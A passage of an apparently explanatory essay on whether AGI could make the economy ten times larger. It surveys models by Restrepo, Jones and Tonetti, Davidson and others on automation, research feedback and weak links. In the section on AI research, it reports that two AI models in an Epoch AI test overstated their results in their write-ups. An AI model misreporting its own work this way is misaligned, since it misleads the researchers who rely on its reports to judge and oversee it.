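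The same problem affects the basic calculation. If capital also grew tenfold, a world economy ten times larger would need about 33 billion AI workers. Even at $10,000 per chip, they would cost $330 trillion, about two and a half times current world GDP, not counting robots. A fast-growing economy with falling chip prices might be able to afford that. But the number of AI workers would then depend on how much people save and how cheaply machines can make machines, as it does in Y = AK + BL. Cunningham extrapolates the yearly doubling from recent trends in chip production, from a period when AI chips took up only a small part of world output.

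### When compute does the work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council for Anthropic, makes compute the main input. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn compute into any kind of useful work, including physical work through machines. Using this knowledge isn't always worthwhile. For example, an AI therapist as good as a human one might need so much compute that the human remained cheaper. Restrepo also assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit.

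He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work that the economy must have more of to keep growing, or whose value would otherwise rise without limit. He suggests that producing energy, feeding people and advancing science may be examples. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. He suggests that hospitality and the arts may be of this kind.

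As compute becomes abundant, it becomes worthwhile to use it for all bottleneck work. If people alone did some of that work, its quantity would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and its value would rise until automating it paid. People may keep some supplementary work, which does not slow growth. If all work is of the bottleneck kind, output ends up as

Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the economy's compute and H is the compute it would take to replace everyone's work. This is Trammell and Korinek's equation with compute in place of capital. Once Q is much larger than H, output grows at the same rate as compute, even if no other technology improves.

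Restrepo's figures allow a rough estimate of how much compute a tenfold rise in output would take. He puts the capacity of the world's computers at 10^21 operations a second and that of a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. Eight billion brains therefore have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of today's computers. For output to be at least ten times what people produced before AGI, computers would need nine times the capacity of all those brains, or about 700,000 to 70 million times the present amount of compute.

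Trammell and Korinek note that the computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that pace the increase would take 16 to 22 years. It would take about 11 years using the lower estimate of the brain's capacity they use, 10^15, and their count of the chips in early 2026. Brain capacity is a crude measure of the compute needed to replace a worker, and Restrepo assumes that compute keeps growing, without modelling how the economy pays for it. The estimate is useful mainly for showing how much computing power would have to be built after someone works out how to make AGI.

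The cost of compute limits wages. If the compute and energy needed to do an hour of a baker's work cost £8, no bakery will pay a person more than £8 for it. In Restrepo's model, the cost of replacing each kind of worker eventually becomes constant, so wages stop rising while output continues to grow, and labour's share of income tends to zero. When the economy has nine times as much compute as it would need to do all human work, workers receive at most a tenth of all income.

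Workers wouldn't necessarily be poorer if their share of output fell to a tenth, because a tenth of a tenfold output equals everything the economy produced before. Restrepo proves that total wages in the AGI economy are at least as high as they were before AGI. He reasons that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so the AGI economy must pay them at least as much.

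Korinek and Suh's result is much worse for workers. With their parameters, full automation leaves the wage 64 per cent below its starting level. Their result differs from Restrepo's because people in his original economy work without machines. Real workers have ovens, vans and computers that make them more productive. After full automation, owners could earn more by using those machines, or the money to replace them, in production without people, so workers in an AGI-free zone would have to pay far more to use them. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if workers need other resources in limited supply. For people who live on wages, Korinek and Suh's starting point is more realistic.

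A tenfold rise in GDP per head could leave most people no richer, or even poorer, unless they own some of the capital or governments redistribute the income from it.

### What the premise settles

All these models produce fast growth by assuming that a manufactured input can replace workers. The simplest version assumes perfect substitution, but capital could also drive growth on its own if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour stayed above one. Trammell and Korinek, citing a review of the evidence, put today's elasticity at or below one. Fast growth therefore requires a change in how production works, and more investment in existing kinds of machines would not be enough.

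Cunningham says AGI has not arrived if a task that only people can do still holds back production. Because he defines AGI this way, his calculation can't show how much growth to expect from an AI system that does 95 per cent of tasks. That growth depends on how heavily production relies on the remaining 5 per cent.

Much of the disagreement over AI's effect on GDP stems from whether people expect machines to become able to do all work. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) compare projections of world GDP per head that range from a few per cent of extra output over a decade to explosive growth. They say the projections differ largely because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not.

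None of the models predicts when the change will happen. Korinek and Suh assume that full automation takes 20 years or five years, depending on the scenario. Hanson mentioned a separate extrapolation from economic history, with a median estimate that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, but he warned that it was very uncertain. World output is growing at about 3 per cent a year, which is evidence against the extrapolation but not against his model, because computers still can't do most jobs more cheaply than people.

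Trammell and Korinek argue that full automation will probably come eventually, even without further progress in robotics. If machines that can do all work can be built at any price, rising wages will one day make them worth buying. Suppose a robot baker costs £1 million a year and a human baker earns £30,000. If wages rise by 2 per cent a year, the robot becomes cheaper after about 177 years. If engineers cut its cost to £60,000 a year, the wait falls to about 35 years.

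## Would automating research make growth faster still?

In the simplest model of full automation, long-run growth is sA − d, where s is the share of output saved, A is the yearly output of a unit of capital, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. Growth never speeds up in this model because A stays the same. If machines also did the research that improves robots, A would rise. With s at 25 per cent and d at 5 per cent, raising A from 1 to 2 would lift growth from 20 to 45 per cent a year.

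### One discovery serves everyone

In *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Charles Jones compares ideas with computers. Giving a million workers a computer each takes a million computers, but one new chip design can make any number of workers more productive. Economists call computers rival goods because one person's use of a computer keeps others from using it, and they call ideas non-rival.

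A second bakery needs its own bakers and ovens, but it can use the same recipe as the first. Doubling the bakers and ovens therefore doubles the bread. If a better recipe also doubles the number of loaves the same bakers and ovens can make, the bakeries produce four times as much bread. This is an example of increasing returns, in which doubling every input, including the quality of the ideas, more than doubles output.

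Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and until now ideas have come from people. Jones concludes that long-run growth in income per person is limited by how fast the number of people looking for ideas grows.

### Ideas get harder to find

Economists describe research with an idea production function:

dA/dt = c × R^l × A^(1−b).

A is now the level of technology, dA/dt is the amount it gains per unit of time, and R is the amount of research. The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent l measures how much extra research helps. If l is 1, doubling research doubles the number of new ideas. If l is 0.5, doubling research yields only about 1.4 times as many, perhaps because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how much harder further progress becomes as technology improves.

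Dividing both sides by A gives technology's growth rate, c × R^l / A^b. If b were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at the same rate forever. With b above zero, they add a smaller percentage each year, so steady growth requires more and more research. If research grows at a rate n, technology eventually grows at l × n / b. Economists call this model semi-endogenous because growth comes from research inside the model but lasts only if something outside it, usually population, keeps adding researchers.

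Korinek and colleagues set l at 1 and b at 2.86, using earlier estimates by Nicholas Bloom and others. With these values, once technology has doubled, keeping it growing at the same rate takes 7.3 times as much research. A permanent doubling of research speeds up growth temporarily but eventually leaves technology only 27 per cent better than it would otherwise have been. Making technology ten times better would take about 720 times as much research.

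Jones uses the rising difficulty of research to explain why US income per person has grown at about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time, and none of them changed the growth rate for long. Perhaps growth would have slowed without them. AI could be the next invention of this kind, in which case growth would continue at 2 per cent instead of slowing. Jones calls that the worst case, and expects AI to change things profoundly over 25 years.

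Once machines do all the research, it can grow as fast as the stock of machines, without more people. Suppose the economy with 20 per cent growth from the start of this section spends a constant share of its output on fully automated research. If technology begins by improving at 1.67 per cent a year, the rate that Korinek and colleagues assume without AI, and b is 2.86, output reaches ten times its starting level in about ten years, compared with 13 if technology stands still. By then the economy is growing at nearly 40 per cent a year.

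Technology improves by only about 40 per cent over those ten years, so most of the tenfold rise still comes from building more machines. On these numbers, automated research matters more for how fast the economy grows after the tenfold rise than for the rise itself.

### Ten thousand years of faster and faster growth

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy argues that something like this has happened before, with people in place of machines. In its data, growth of world output first exceeded 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than 6,000 years and the second about 500.

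The explanation is a feedback loop in which better farming produced more food, more food allowed more people to survive, and more people had more ideas, including ideas about farming. In the idea production function, R rose with output, fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

The loop broke around 1880. As families in industrial countries became richer, they began to have fewer children, so extra output made people better off but no longer led to more people. Growth in the richest countries then stopped accelerating, as the theory predicts. Davidson expects it to slow this century unless AI changes the trend, because population growth is slowing.

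AI workers could restore the feedback loop between income and new ideas. People can't quickly turn extra income into more human researchers, but they could spend it on more AI systems, which would find more ideas and raise income further.

David Roodman, then Davidson's colleague, fitted a simple curve to the 12,000-year record and found that it reaches infinite output by 2047. His growth model, built on the same idea, gives a median date of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth. Davidson does not accept these dates as forecasts, because the model assumes that population still rises with output and predicts faster growth since 1960 than the world has had. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth at more than one in three if AI that can replace workers is developed, and at more than 10 per cent for this century after allowing for the chance that nobody develops it in time.

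The early data are weak evidence because nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE or in 1400, and estimates for such dates depend heavily on guesses about population. The data also fit patterns other than a smooth acceleration over thousands of years. Most research on very long-run growth describes one big change around the Industrial Revolution, from slow growth to fast growth. Growth does seem to have risen throughout 1500 to 1900, but a single change spread over several centuries would look the same.

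There is some evidence for each view. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had little contact with one another before 1500. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, as one would expect if more people meant more ideas. The probability of an exact match by chance is one in 120. But Eurasia also had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which could explain both its larger population and its better technology. On the other side, growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than Roodman's own model can easily explain.

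If the single-change view is right, a new supply of AI researchers would not necessarily restart a long historical acceleration. That would weaken the analogy, but a growth rate that has jumped once might jump again. Davidson also points out that models built only to explain the past century predict explosive growth when machines can replace workers, so the case for such growth does not depend on the ancient data. The history adds some support, but the argument about research and machines is stronger.

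### How much automation would be enough?

Davidson has since worked with three economists on a more exact condition. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, summarises a 2026 technical paper that combines an economic loop with a technological one. In the economic loop, AI workers raise output, and people invest part of it in chips that run more AI workers. In the technological loop, AI workers improve AI software and chips, so the same spending buys more or better AI work.

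The technological loop can in principle run away without the economic one. If the amount of effective research rises in proportion to technology, A can replace R in the idea production function, which becomes

dA/dt = c × A^(1+l−b).

Technology then grows at an accelerating rate only if l is greater than b. The values for the economy as a whole, 1 for l and 2.86 for b, are far from meeting this condition, but a field where ideas become harder to find at a slower rate could meet it.

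A simplified version of the model, with one kind of technology for the whole economy, shows how the loops add up. Suppose machines take over a share f of what workers do, in research as well as production. Labour's share of income starts at 60 per cent and l is 1. Then 1 per cent more capital raises output directly by 0.4 + 0.6f per cent. It also raises research by f per cent, which eventually improves technology by f/b per cent. Growth becomes explosive if

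0.4 + 0.6f + f/b > 1.

The first two terms are the economic loop, which reaches 1 only when machines do all the work. The last term is the technological loop. Suppose machines do 20 per cent of the work. If b is 3.1, the estimate for total factor productivity, the sum is 0.58 and growth doesn't explode. If b is a tenth of that, the sum is 1.17 and growth explodes. Machines must do 65 per cent of the work to reach the threshold in the first case, but only 16 per cent in the second.

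In their full model, which has separate technologies for software, hardware and everything else, Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive once machines take over 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector. The threshold is low largely because returns to research have diminished much more slowly in chips than elsewhere. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

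Automating 8 per cent of tasks would already double long-run growth. The effect rises steeply because halving the gap between the sum and 1 doubles the growth rate, just as Hanson's formula divides by the small number that remains after adding up the exponents.

The world is still well below 13 per cent. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect about 14 per cent of tasks in the US economy, and that people used it about a tenth of the time when doing those tasks. AI was therefore used in about 1.4 per cent of the work, and in much of that work it helped workers rather than replacing them.

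Davidson and colleagues say that an economy just above the threshold could still take many decades to reach the point where the model's output becomes infinite. In one rough calculation, getting there takes less than six years if AI does all software research and a small fraction of everything else.

Both the 13 per cent and the six years depend on an assumed elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, which means abundant machine work can always make up for scarce human work. The four authors think that tasks only people can do will hold growth back, although they also find that automating new tasks fast enough could offset this. The 13 per cent is therefore useful for showing how strongly the loops reinforce each other, but it is a poor guide to when growth would take off.

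### The case for a small effect

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* gives a very different result for research from that paper, though Anton Korinek is an author of both. In the most extreme of its three scenarios for the United States, machines do about 27 per cent of all work by 2030, twice the 13 per cent threshold. Yet the stock of ideas is then only 0.61 per cent larger than without AI. In the other two scenarios it is 0.20 and 0.07 per cent larger.

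Korinek and colleagues assume that research takes the same share of GDP with AI as without it, so AI increases research only in proportion to output. In the extreme scenario, the research budget is about 32 per cent larger by 2030 than it would be without AI, which raises growth in the stock of ideas from 1.67 to 2.02 per cent a year. If the budget stayed that much larger permanently, the stock would end up 10 per cent bigger, but most of the gain would take decades.

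They say the result is probably a lower bound. In their model, research makes people more productive at everything they do, but it does not improve AI or automate any new tasks. Progress in AI follows a path they choose in advance, which already includes any help AI gives to its own development, so the part of the model that measures innovation leaves out the technological loop. The model may also understate the effect because it gives research the same mix of desk work and physical work as the rest of the economy. Research probably involves more desk work than construction or catering, so AI would speed it up more.

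Still, physical work could limit research a good deal. If half the time it takes to develop a drug goes on desk work and half on trials, AI that does the desk work instantly only doubles the speed. Even if desk work took nine-tenths of the time, development could become at most ten times faster. Jones says an AI model took five minutes to correctly solve a growth theory problem that takes him an hour or two at a whiteboard, but growth theory needs no laboratory. He accepts that other fields need experiments, but thinks AI could help choose and design them, and that capable robots could eventually carry them out.

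Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, argues that when growth models predict infinite output, it is a sign that the models have broken down. He thinks explosive growth would require businesses to adopt AI instantly and data centres to get permits without delay.

If each round of investment took a year to raise output, output could never become infinite, but growth could still accelerate from one round to the next. A tenfold rise also doesn't depend on the model being accurate as output approaches infinity. World output rose sixteenfold in the 20th century, so a factor of ten is within the range that economists have studied.

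The speed is outside that range, and here Rinehart has better support from the economist Matt Clancy, whom he quotes. If GDP per head grew by 20 per cent a year for ten years, it would rise as much as it does in about 90 years at the usual 2 per cent. Clancy doubts that models of ordinary growth can describe such a decade, because a simplification that did no harm at 2 per cent might be badly wrong at 20. His doubt is a reason to be less sure of any figure from the models, including low ones, but it doesn't show that growth would stay close to its present rate.

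### What AI has done for AI research so far

The technological loop should appear first at AI companies, whose researchers work mostly on computers and were among the first to use AI heavily. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks looking for the loop at Anthropic and reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many tests, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration comes from AI. If those figures are right, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

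*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the tests use tasks with clear answers, where progress may be easier than in ordinary work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

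Even so, this is the best available evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. But a single doubling isn't enough to sustain the loop. Better AI must keep speeding up research by enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but one year of data can't show whether the loop will keep strengthening.

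A doubling at one AI company would also fall far short of doubling world growth. Suppose AI permanently doubled the productivity of all research, from medicine to farming. Growth in the stock of ideas would rise from 1.67 to about 3.3 per cent a year, and if output growth rose by the same amount, world growth would go from 3 to roughly 4.7 per cent. A tenfold rise in output would then take 50 years instead of 78, or longer if researchers did not keep increasing their efforts as ideas got harder to find.

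A test by the research group Epoch AI shows that AI researchers still do much of their work themselves. In the test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), AI models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

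Epoch AI's test is limited evidence because it covered only one invention and two models, and newer models may do better. Its result is also compatible with METR's. At Anthropic, people choose the questions and judge the answers while AI does much of the other work, whereas Epoch AI's test left the whole project to the model. The growth condition depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, so AI could speed up growth without being able to complete a project alone. But if people must still choose the questions and judge the answers, the number of people who can do this well will limit how fast research goes.

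## Could a few slow tasks hold the whole economy back?

If the people who choose research questions limit how fast research can go, a few slow tasks might limit the rest of the economy too. Economists call such tasks weak links because they are essential to production and improve slowly. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 partly inspired the best-known model of weak links, which Michael Kremer published in 1993. Cold weather had made the shuttle's rubber seals brittle, and better engines or computers would not have saved it.

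### Why spending moves to whatever improves slowest

In 1967 the economist William Baumol described how tasks with slow productivity growth come to dominate spending, a pattern known as Baumol's cost disease. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones summarize his observation that industries with rapid productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, often shrink as a share of GDP, while those with slower growth, perhaps including many services, take up a larger share.

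Suppose a town has 100 workers, each able to bake one loaf or give one haircut a day, and its people always buy one haircut per loaf. Fifty workers bake and fifty cut hair. Then better ovens let each baker make ten loaves a day. The town now needs only about 9 bakers, and the other 91 workers cut hair, so it gets 91 loaves and 91 haircuts a day instead of 50 of each. Productivity in baking has risen tenfold, but the town's output has risen by only 82 per cent, and 91 per cent of spending now goes on haircuts. Even if bread needed no bakers, output could only double.

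The example assumes that people won't accept more bread in place of a haircut, so the elasticity of substitution is zero. If it were above one, people would switch to bread so much as it got cheaper that bread would take up a larger share of their spending, and there would be no cost disease.

Aghion and his co-authors build this into a model in which GDP combines many tasks with an elasticity below one. Machines do some of the tasks and people do the rest. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ratio of machine income to wages is

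(b / (1 − b))² ÷ (K / L),

where b is the share of tasks that machines do, K is the number of machines and L the number of workers. Doubling the number of machines halves this ratio, because the price of what they make falls faster than the quantity rises. Raising b from 50 to 59 per cent restores it. The shares of income therefore depend on a race between building more machines and giving them new tasks.

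In one version of the model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. If that fraction is 1 per cent and the elasticity is 0.5, output per person eventually grows by 2 per cent a year. In this example, about a third of all income eventually goes to machines, and people earn the other two-thirds while doing a share of tasks that shrinks towards zero. This version fits the past century better than an older model by Joseph Zeira, in which more automation always means faster growth and a larger share of income for capital.

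### How much automation would a tenfold rise take?

A simple illustration shows how tight the limit is. Imagine an economy of equally important tasks, all done by people at first. Machines take over a share b of them and produce unlimited output for nothing, and the displaced workers spread out evenly over the remaining tasks. Total output then multiplies by

(1 − b)^(−1/(1−s)),

where s is the elasticity between tasks. With s at 0.5, machines have to do 68 per cent of tasks to make output ten times larger. The free output would multiply the total by 3.2 on its own. The displaced workers multiply it by another 3.2, because each remaining task now has 3.2 times as many people working on it.

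| Elasticity between tasks | Automated share for tenfold output, if displaced workers move | The same, if displaced workers stay idle |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 90% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 90% |
| 0.75 | 44% | 54% |

Weak links can therefore cap output and still allow a tenfold rise. If people always had to do 5 per cent of tasks, output in this economy could grow twentyfold with an elasticity near zero, and four hundredfold with an elasticity of 0.5.

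The illustration overstates what machines can do, because their output is always limited. If they raised the output of each automated task only tenfold, automating 68 per cent of tasks would multiply total output by 5.9 when the elasticity is 0.5. Automating 90 per cent would raise total output tenfold at any elasticity, because the remaining tasks would have ten times as many workers and the output of every task would rise tenfold.

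The tenfold figure also optimistically assumes that all displaced workers find a place in the remaining tasks. If only half did, output would rise 6.6 times. Korinek and colleagues note that a software engineer may find it difficult to become an electrician, and in their extreme scenario nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030. Some of the remaining work may not have room for many more people anyway, since kindergarten children wouldn't learn ten times as much from ten times as many teachers.

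Some widely quoted low estimates also depend on what happens to displaced workers. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how much unlimited free software would raise US GDP. Software is about 2 per cent of GDP, so the gain is about 2 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5, and less than 1 per cent with 0.3. The same calculation for all cognitive work, which the paper puts at a third of GDP, gives a gain of only 18 per cent with an elasticity of 0.3. Conversable Economist reports a similar result from another article by Jones, a 19 per cent gain from automating half of all inputs, which matches the formula with an elasticity of 0.2.

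These calculations hold the rest of the economy fixed, so the displaced workers add nothing to it. In the illustration, automating a third of tasks with an elasticity of 0.3 raises output by 19 per cent if the displaced workers stay idle and by 78 per cent if they all move to the remaining tasks. The 19 per cent figure is reasonable for the first year or two but much too low for the long run, unless the displaced workers never find other useful work.

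### What seventy years of automation suggest

Jones and Tonetti, economists at Stanford, also try to measure how much automation has contributed to growth. They use US government accounts for the whole private business sector from 1950 to 2023, for farming from 1950 to 2021, and for computers, motor vehicles, retail and software from 1987 to 2017. Total factor productivity (TFP) in the private business sector grew by 1.2 per cent a year.

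No statistical office records what share of tasks machines do, so the estimates here come from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which searches for sources and writes reports. For each sector, it listed at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do, then estimated how far machines had taken over each one at roughly ten-year intervals. By these estimates, machines did a third of tasks in the private business sector in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, taking over an average of 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

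The calculation also depends on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that the tasks machines take over use, on average, at least as much labour as the typical task still done by people. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, while tasks that are easy for people, such as walking or folding clothes, tend to be hard for machines. The assumption seems right for threshing grain and adding up accounts, and they say future work could test it.

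In the model, labour productivity includes the effect of concentrating workers on fewer tasks. The accounts imply that it grew by 2.3 per cent a year. With an elasticity of 0.3, the concentration alone accounts for 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 per cent. That leaves about −0.1 per cent for people getting better at particular tasks and every other source of growth. So nearly all TFP growth must have come from machines, which improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

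Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same rate but had never taken on a new task after 1950. At least 87 per cent of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at threshing and adding, but further improvement would hardly have mattered because those tasks were already cheap. Stopping automation in 1987 would have removed at least 57 per cent of later TFP growth in the car industry, and about half in retail and software.

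If this is right, making AI better at tasks that machines already do will add little to GDP, and how fast machines take on new tasks will matter far more. In the illustration, with an elasticity of 0.3, a tenfold rise in GDP within 15 years would require machines to take over about 10 per cent of the remaining human tasks every year, six times the average rate since 1950.

The 87 per cent figure could be far off. If machines took over tasks at half the rate ChatGPT reported, the minimum by which they outpaced people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth. The loss is 57 per cent with an elasticity of 0.1 and 134 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5, which means that productivity would have fallen. In an earlier draft, from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti said that essentially all the growth would have been lost, and called the ChatGPT estimates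 the key "weak link" in their results. The exercise also assumes that engineers would have improved the machines of 1950 just as quickly with no new uses in prospect, which Jones and Tonetti concede may not hold. The general finding is still believable, because improving a single task such as threshing would not have made people rich.

### Two simulations of the future

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add the feedback loop between research and output to the model, with machines taking over more tasks in both as they improve. In one scenario, machines keep improving at the pace seen across the whole private business sector. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they outpaced people by 9.5 percentage points a year.

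If the private sector as a whole continues its pattern, growth speeds up for decades but reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be with constant growth. It rises to ten times its 2020 level early in the next century, about 30 years sooner than it would with steady growth of 2 per cent a year.

If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and nears 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. US income per person would pass ten times its 2020 level shortly before 2050. In a faster version, from slides dated May 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) shows growth of 13 per cent in 2040, which would bring the tenfold level forward to about 2045. These dates look too early, because both versions start with growth above 4 per cent in 2020, a rate the US economy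 has not sustained since.

Jones and Tonetti call the growth explosion slow because it takes 40 years. Their paper's subtitle is about taming the explosion, but in one of its two main simulations people still become ten times richer within a working lifetime.

They also run a case in which people must do 3 per cent of tasks for ever. Growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work. But under their formulas, output per person would still become about 18 times larger as the share of tasks done by people fell from 19 per cent in 2023 to 3 per cent, leaving aside slow changes in human skill and other productivity. To keep the increase below tenfold, people would have to keep doing nearly a quarter of the tasks they do now.

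The long-run growth rates are not very reliable. In the private-sector simulation, the strength of the feedback is 0.95, which implies that growth will eventually settle at 19 per cent a year. At 0.90 it would settle at 9 per cent, and above 1 it would explode. A small error in the history of automation could move the result from one of these outcomes to another, although growth would approach any of them so slowly that the next few decades would look much the same.

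Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks according to a fixed formula, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where a breakthrough would earn them the most. Restrepo's argument that bottleneck work attracts automation as it becomes more valuable relies on the same incentive. The labour that holds growth back in the model also comes only from people, and Coey suggests adding digital workers, a form of labour that grows with investment.

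That criticism is fair, but aiming research at a problem doesn't guarantee a quick solution. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model machines that learn tasks from data. They find that the last tasks are automated slowly, even in an economy that eventually automates everything. In their model, the share of tasks done by people falls as a power of time. If it fell in proportion to 1/t, for example, each halving would take as long as the whole process had taken until then.

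### How good is the evidence on the elasticity?

This argument depends on the elasticity between tasks, and economists have little direct evidence on it. Jones and Tonetti infer it from the elasticity between capital and labour, which many studies have estimated. When machines become cheaper, firms can use more of them for the tasks machines already do, and can also give them new tasks. The estimates include both responses, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of earlier studies that argues for a mean of 0.3, along with newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7, and they use 0.3.

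An upper limit somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7 still allows very different results. In the illustration with workers who move, a tenfold rise takes 80 per cent automation at 0.3 but only 50 per cent at 0.7. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which comes from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and they note that other estimates are above one. But an estimate for broad occupations may not hold for tasks, since an employer may be able to replace some clerks with technicians and still need someone to answer the door.

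Computers' share of income in the US private business sector rose to about 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though computers are now much more widely used. Because computers have kept getting cheaper, a falling share is what we would expect if the elasticity were below one.

The fall in computers' share is weaker evidence for an elasticity as low as 0.3. If computing had become only ten times cheaper since 2000 and computers had taken on no new tasks, an elasticity of 0.3 would have reduced their share to below 1 per cent. On the same assumptions, a fall to 3.0 per cent would imply an elasticity of about 0.84. Computers did take on new tasks, which would have held their share up, so the true elasticity could be much lower than 0.84. But we can't separate the effect of new tasks from that of cheaper computing using the share alone, and the figures come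 from a 2024 release, before much of the recent building of data centres.

There is also a simple argument that the elasticity must be below one. If it were one or higher, unlimited output of a single task would make total output unlimited. An ordinary desktop computer is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, yet people are nowhere near 100 million times richer. This is persuasive evidence that the elasticity is below one, but it doesn't help to choose between 0.3 and 0.7. All the estimates also come from far smaller changes than AGI would bring.

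### If machines can do everything

If AI and robots can do every task, no human weak link remains, and Jones and Tonetti agree with the optimists on this point. In their model, growth explodes once machines do the last task. Cunningham therefore reads papers like theirs as forecasts that AGI is decades away, and asks why economists are so confident of that.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) frames the disagreement as one about timing. Jones and Tonetti expect people to go on doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to do whichever of these tasks growth requires better than people by about 2030, and expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. Bayesian Investor argues that Jones's own model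 should produce similar growth on that timetable, because the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links.

The logic is sound, but there is much less evidence for the date. The date rests partly on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, which cover computer work, and on the claim that physical work will follow the same pattern. Jones's slides cite self-driving cars as a warning. Robot cars completed a desert race in 2005, but more than 20 years later most drivers are still human.

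Erdil and Besiroglu complain that many objections to explosive growth don't include an estimate of how much growth a bottleneck would allow. That complaint doesn't apply to Jones and Tonetti, who do give numbers. But the slow growth they find comes from the years when people still do essential work, so it is a reason to expect a long wait for a tenfold rise but little evidence about what AGI would do once it existed.

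Even then, a machine that can do a task may not do it quickly, or at all. A law may require a human judge. A hospital may want years of evidence before it leaves robots alone with patients at night. Jones points out that electricity took decades to raise output, partly because factories had to change their layout to make use of it. Some customers may prefer a person. And some things take time whoever does them, such as letting dough rise or finding out whether a drug is still safe after five years.

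Fixed delays need not prevent a tenfold rise in output, because many slow tasks can run at the same time. Dough needs hours to rise, but a bakery with ten times as many bowls can raise ten times as much of it overnight. Delays matter more in research, where one trial often has to finish before the next can begin. They could slow growth for a long time without limiting how large the economy eventually becomes.

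Rules that reserve work for people would cap output, but at a fairly high level. In the illustration with an elasticity of 0.3, output could still rise tenfold even if the law reserved a fifth of all work for people, provided that displaced workers were free to do that work.

A rule that fixes the amount of output is much more restrictive. Suppose a planning office approves 500 buildings a year, however many people and robots are ready to build. If tasks that now take 5 per cent of spending stayed at their present output and everything else became unlimited, total output could rise to only 3.6 times its present level with an elasticity of 0.3. At that elasticity, a tenfold rise would be possible only if the frozen tasks took up less than half a per cent of spending today. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling would be 20 times the present level, so whether such rules could prevent a tenfold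 rise depends on the elasticity, which is uncertain.

Cunningham replies that rules would have to hold output further and further below what was possible, and that the rewards for dodging them, or for breaking away from the country that imposed them, would become enormous. This is convincing for goods that can cross a border, but less so for houses, hospitals and schools, which have to be near the people who use them. Expensive cities have kept strict limits on building for decades, even though building more would be profitable.

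## Would people want ten times as much, and could they pay for it?

Bakeries that could make ten times as much bread would do so only if people bought it. Growth models usually assume that people consume or invest whatever the economy can produce. That assumption would fail if people ran out of things they wanted, or if the people who wanted more had no money.

### Do people run out of things to buy?

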